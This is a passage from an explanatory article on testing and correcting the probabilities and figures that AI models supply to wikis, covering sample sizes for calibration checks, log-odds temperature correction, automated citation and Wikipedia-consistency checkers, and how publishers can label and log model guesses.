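0.64 / (0.64 + 0.24) ≈ 73%.

The second opinion has added three points. The studies of priors and of student marks found something closer to this second case, with models from different companies sharing most of their errors. That isn't surprising, since the models learn from much the same text. With web search on, they may also read the same page, in which case their matching answers are two copies of one source.

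Disagreement between models is more useful than agreement. If one model gives 30% and another 75%, at least one of them is far off, and the reader knows not to rely on either without further checking. A person with relevant experience, or a model with data that the first one lacked, is a better source for a second opinion than another model answering from memory.

### How many settled claims it takes

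The only direct test of a model's percentages is to score a batch of them, and small batches settle very little. Suppose a wiki gives many claims an 80% chance, and someone suspects that only 70% of them are true. The usual way to plan such a test allows a 5% risk of a false alarm if the 80% is accurate, and asks for an 80% chance of detecting the problem if the true rate is 70%. With p₀ for the stated rate and p₁ for the suspected one, the number of claims needed is

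n = [1.96 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

= [1.96 × 0.4 + 0.84 × 0.458]² / 0.1² ≈ 137.

The 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for the 5% and the 80%. The tester checks 137 claims, of which about 110 should be true if the percentages are accurate. If 100 or fewer are true, the tester concludes that the percentages are too high. Detecting a larger gap takes far fewer claims.

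| Stated | True rate | Claims needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | 528 |
| 80% | 70% | 137 |
| 80% | 60% | 36 |
| 90% | 80% | 86 |
| 90% | 75% | 41 |
| 50% | 40% | 194 |

Real batches contain many different percentages, which the tester can pool. The expected number of true claims is the sum of the probabilities, Σpᵢ, and the typical random deviation from it is √Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ). When ChatGPT tried to settle 87 open conjectures, its probabilities implied about 54 solutions, give or take 4 or 5, but it found nine. That gap is about ten times the random deviation, so it would have been obvious from a much smaller batch. Pooling can hide errors, though, because percentages that are too high in one subject can cancel percentages that are too low in another.

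All of this assumes that the claims are independent. Claims on the same wiki page often aren't, since one misunderstanding can spoil several of them. If the claims come in groups of five, and the outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.2, the tester needs

1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8

times as many, or about 247 claims instead of 137. It's better to take one claim from each of many pages.

How a tester chooses the claims matters at least as much as how many they check. Picking claims that look wrong will make the model seem less reliable than it is, and picking claims that are easy to look up may make it seem more reliable, because the model probably saw well-documented facts in training. Choosing claims at random avoids the first problem but only partly avoids the second, since some of the chosen claims will be impossible to confirm or refute. The tester should report how many of these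 there were.

Estimates of statistics need fewer lookups, because each lookup shows how large the error is, not just whether there is one. If the tester sorts the errors from 20 lookups by size, the model's typical (median) error lies between the sixth and the fifteenth with about 95% confidence. To check grades, someone has to grade a sample of the same work by hand, and 30 to 100 pieces were enough in the study of school essays.

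### Correcting a model's percentages

When a batch shows that a model's percentages are too extreme, a simple formula can pull later ones back by dividing their log-odds by a fixed number. Dividing by 2 turns 90% into 75%:

ln(0.90/0.10) ≈ 2.20, half of that is 1.10, and 1 / (1 + e^(−1.10)) ≈ 0.75.

Halving the log-odds is the same as taking the square root of the odds, so 9 to 1 becomes 3 to 1. The same correction turns 99% into 91% and 60% into 55%, and leaves 50% unchanged. It can't correct a stated 100%, because half of infinite log-odds is still infinite. It also keeps the percentages in the same order, so it doesn't make a model any better at telling true claims from false ones.

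Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models*, tested this kind of correction on probabilities that three models wrote out as text. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, sentences by six emotions, and requests to a voice assistant by 60 types. With pᵢ for the stated probability of option i, the corrected one is

pᵢ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ).

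With two options and τ = 2, this halves the log-odds. A τ above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and a τ below 1 raises it. The team chose τ for each model and task using examples with known answers.

| Best τ | Film reviews | Emotions | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 1.12 | 1.26 | 1.53 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.64 | 0.83 | 1.67 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 1.39 | 1.75 | 1.65 |

The correction reduced calibration error on the task it was fitted to. Claude 3's error fell from 5.2 to 1.0 percentage points on film reviews and from 11.1 to 7.8 on requests. But Claude 3 was underconfident about reviews and overconfident about requests, so the correction for either task would have made its percentages less accurate on the other. For a choice between two options, the τ for reviews changes a stated 90% to 97%, while the τ for requests changes it to 79%. Mixtral was overconfident on all three tasks,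 so a correction fitted to one would at least have moved its percentages in the right direction on the others.

These models are old, but nothing suggests that newer ones have the same bias on every subject. Even a technical setting can matter. When the team made Claude 3's replies more random, the best τ for requests fell from 1.67 to 1.33. A correction is therefore safest with the model, instructions and kind of question it was fitted on, and whoever fits it should test it on other claims.

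Adjusting τ can't fix every error in a model's percentages. The stated chances for the open conjectures averaged 62%, but only about 10% were solved. Dividing the log-odds by τ, which is positive, can bring 62% close to 50% but never below it. To reach 10%, the formula would also have to subtract a constant of about 2.6 from the log-odds. That constant would reflect how hard those conjectures were, so it would make estimates for schoolbook exercises far too low.

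Software for this method expects a model's raw scores, but a user may enter the stated probabilities instead. Wang and colleagues show that this makes the probabilities more even. With two options, no probability can be above 73% before the correction is applied, so a stated 99% becomes 73% and a stated 90% becomes 69%. Taking logarithms of the probabilities first, as in the formula above, avoids this.

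### Checks that software can do

A model can compare a cited sentence with its source, as on the Longterm Wiki, but the share of citations that it passes isn't the share that are accurate. If the checker passes a share g of the good citations and a share b of the bad ones, the true share of good ones is

(share passed − b) / (g − b).

Suppose a checker passes 83% of all citations, including 98% of the good ones. If it also passes 10% of the bad ones, then 83% of the citations are good, but if it passes 40% of the bad ones, only 74% are good. Finding out which figure is right requires checking some of the citations by hand.

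Such a checker has no source to compare an uncited estimate with, but software can look for a contradiction elsewhere in the same reference work. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues at Stanford University built a system that does this for the English Wikipedia, described in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*. The system searches for passages related to a given fact, tells similar names apart and clarifies unfamiliar terms, then scores from 0 to 1 how likely the fact is to conflict with something it found.

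The team ran the system on 700 randomly chosen facts from a November 2024 copy of Wikipedia. It flagged 44, and people confirmed that 23 of those contradicted another passage. That is 3.3% of the 700, with a 99% interval from 1.6% to 5.0%. The real share is probably higher, since the system will have missed some contradictions. About half of its warnings were false, but checking 44 facts is still much less work for an editor than checking 700.

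The tool judges facts less well without a human. On a harder set of facts, the best fully automatic system had an AUROC of 0.751, meaning it gave a contradicted fact a higher score than a consistent one about three times in four. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with the tool than with search engines and chatbots, though the researchers had chosen the articles because they contained several contradictions.

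The study also shows that ordinary fact-checking can pass a wrong claim if it stops at the first passage that supports it. A Wikipedia table dated the French title of Duke of Châtellerault to 1492, the year its first holder was born, but other passages correctly state that he received the title in 1515. In FEVEROUS, a collection of claims that researchers use to test fact-checking systems, 7.3% of the claims marked as supported by Wikipedia conflicted with something else in Wikipedia.

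On the Longterm Wiki, a search of this kind could find that one page puts the reduction in safety evaluations at 40–60% and another at 70–80%. It would probably miss the energy-label claim unless another page gave different figures. It would also miss a guess that a model had copied onto ten pages, because the figures would all match.

### What publishers can record

Most of these checks would be easier if publishers saved the exact model version, the date and the prompt whenever a model produced a number. The version lets a reader look up the model's record on similar questions, and the date shows what the model could have known. The prompt shows whether the model was given a one-sided description, such as one that mentioned a start-up's loyal customers but not its rising expenses. Publishers should also save any documents the model received and record whether it could search the web. Software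 that already writes the pages can store all this automatically.

Publishers can also ask the model for each number several times and save every answer. If ten answers range from 20% to 45%, reporting that range is more honest than reporting a single 30%, even though the true value may lie outside it. For forecasts, publishers should also record the date and the source that will settle the question.

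Most readers won't open such a record, and they can easily miss a notice on the front page, so the number itself needs a visible label. An invented example is "about 30% (guess by Claude Opus 5.5, December 2026)". When someone copies the sentence, the label stays with the number unless they delete it on purpose. Every guess needs a label, because readers will assume that unlabelled numbers have been checked.

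Energy labels are a useful precedent. Since 2021, the new labels have carried a QR code that leads to the product's entry in a public database, according to the European Commission's 2026 report. Inspectors find that the database saves them time, though it doesn't guarantee that the grades are right. In one project, laboratories tested 265 products that inspectors had mostly chosen because they expected problems, and 43% missed their stated energy performance by more than the rules allow. But when a wrong grade has a record behind it, an inspector can find the error and the manufacturer has to answer for it.

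A wiki can do the same by keeping old guesses after replacing them. If an editor overwrites a 70% with a 40% the week before the outcome is known, the page will look well calibrated and nobody can score the original guess. If a wiki logged 300 dated forecasts and half of them were settled, it would have 150 outcomes, enough to tell whether its percentages are off by about ten points.
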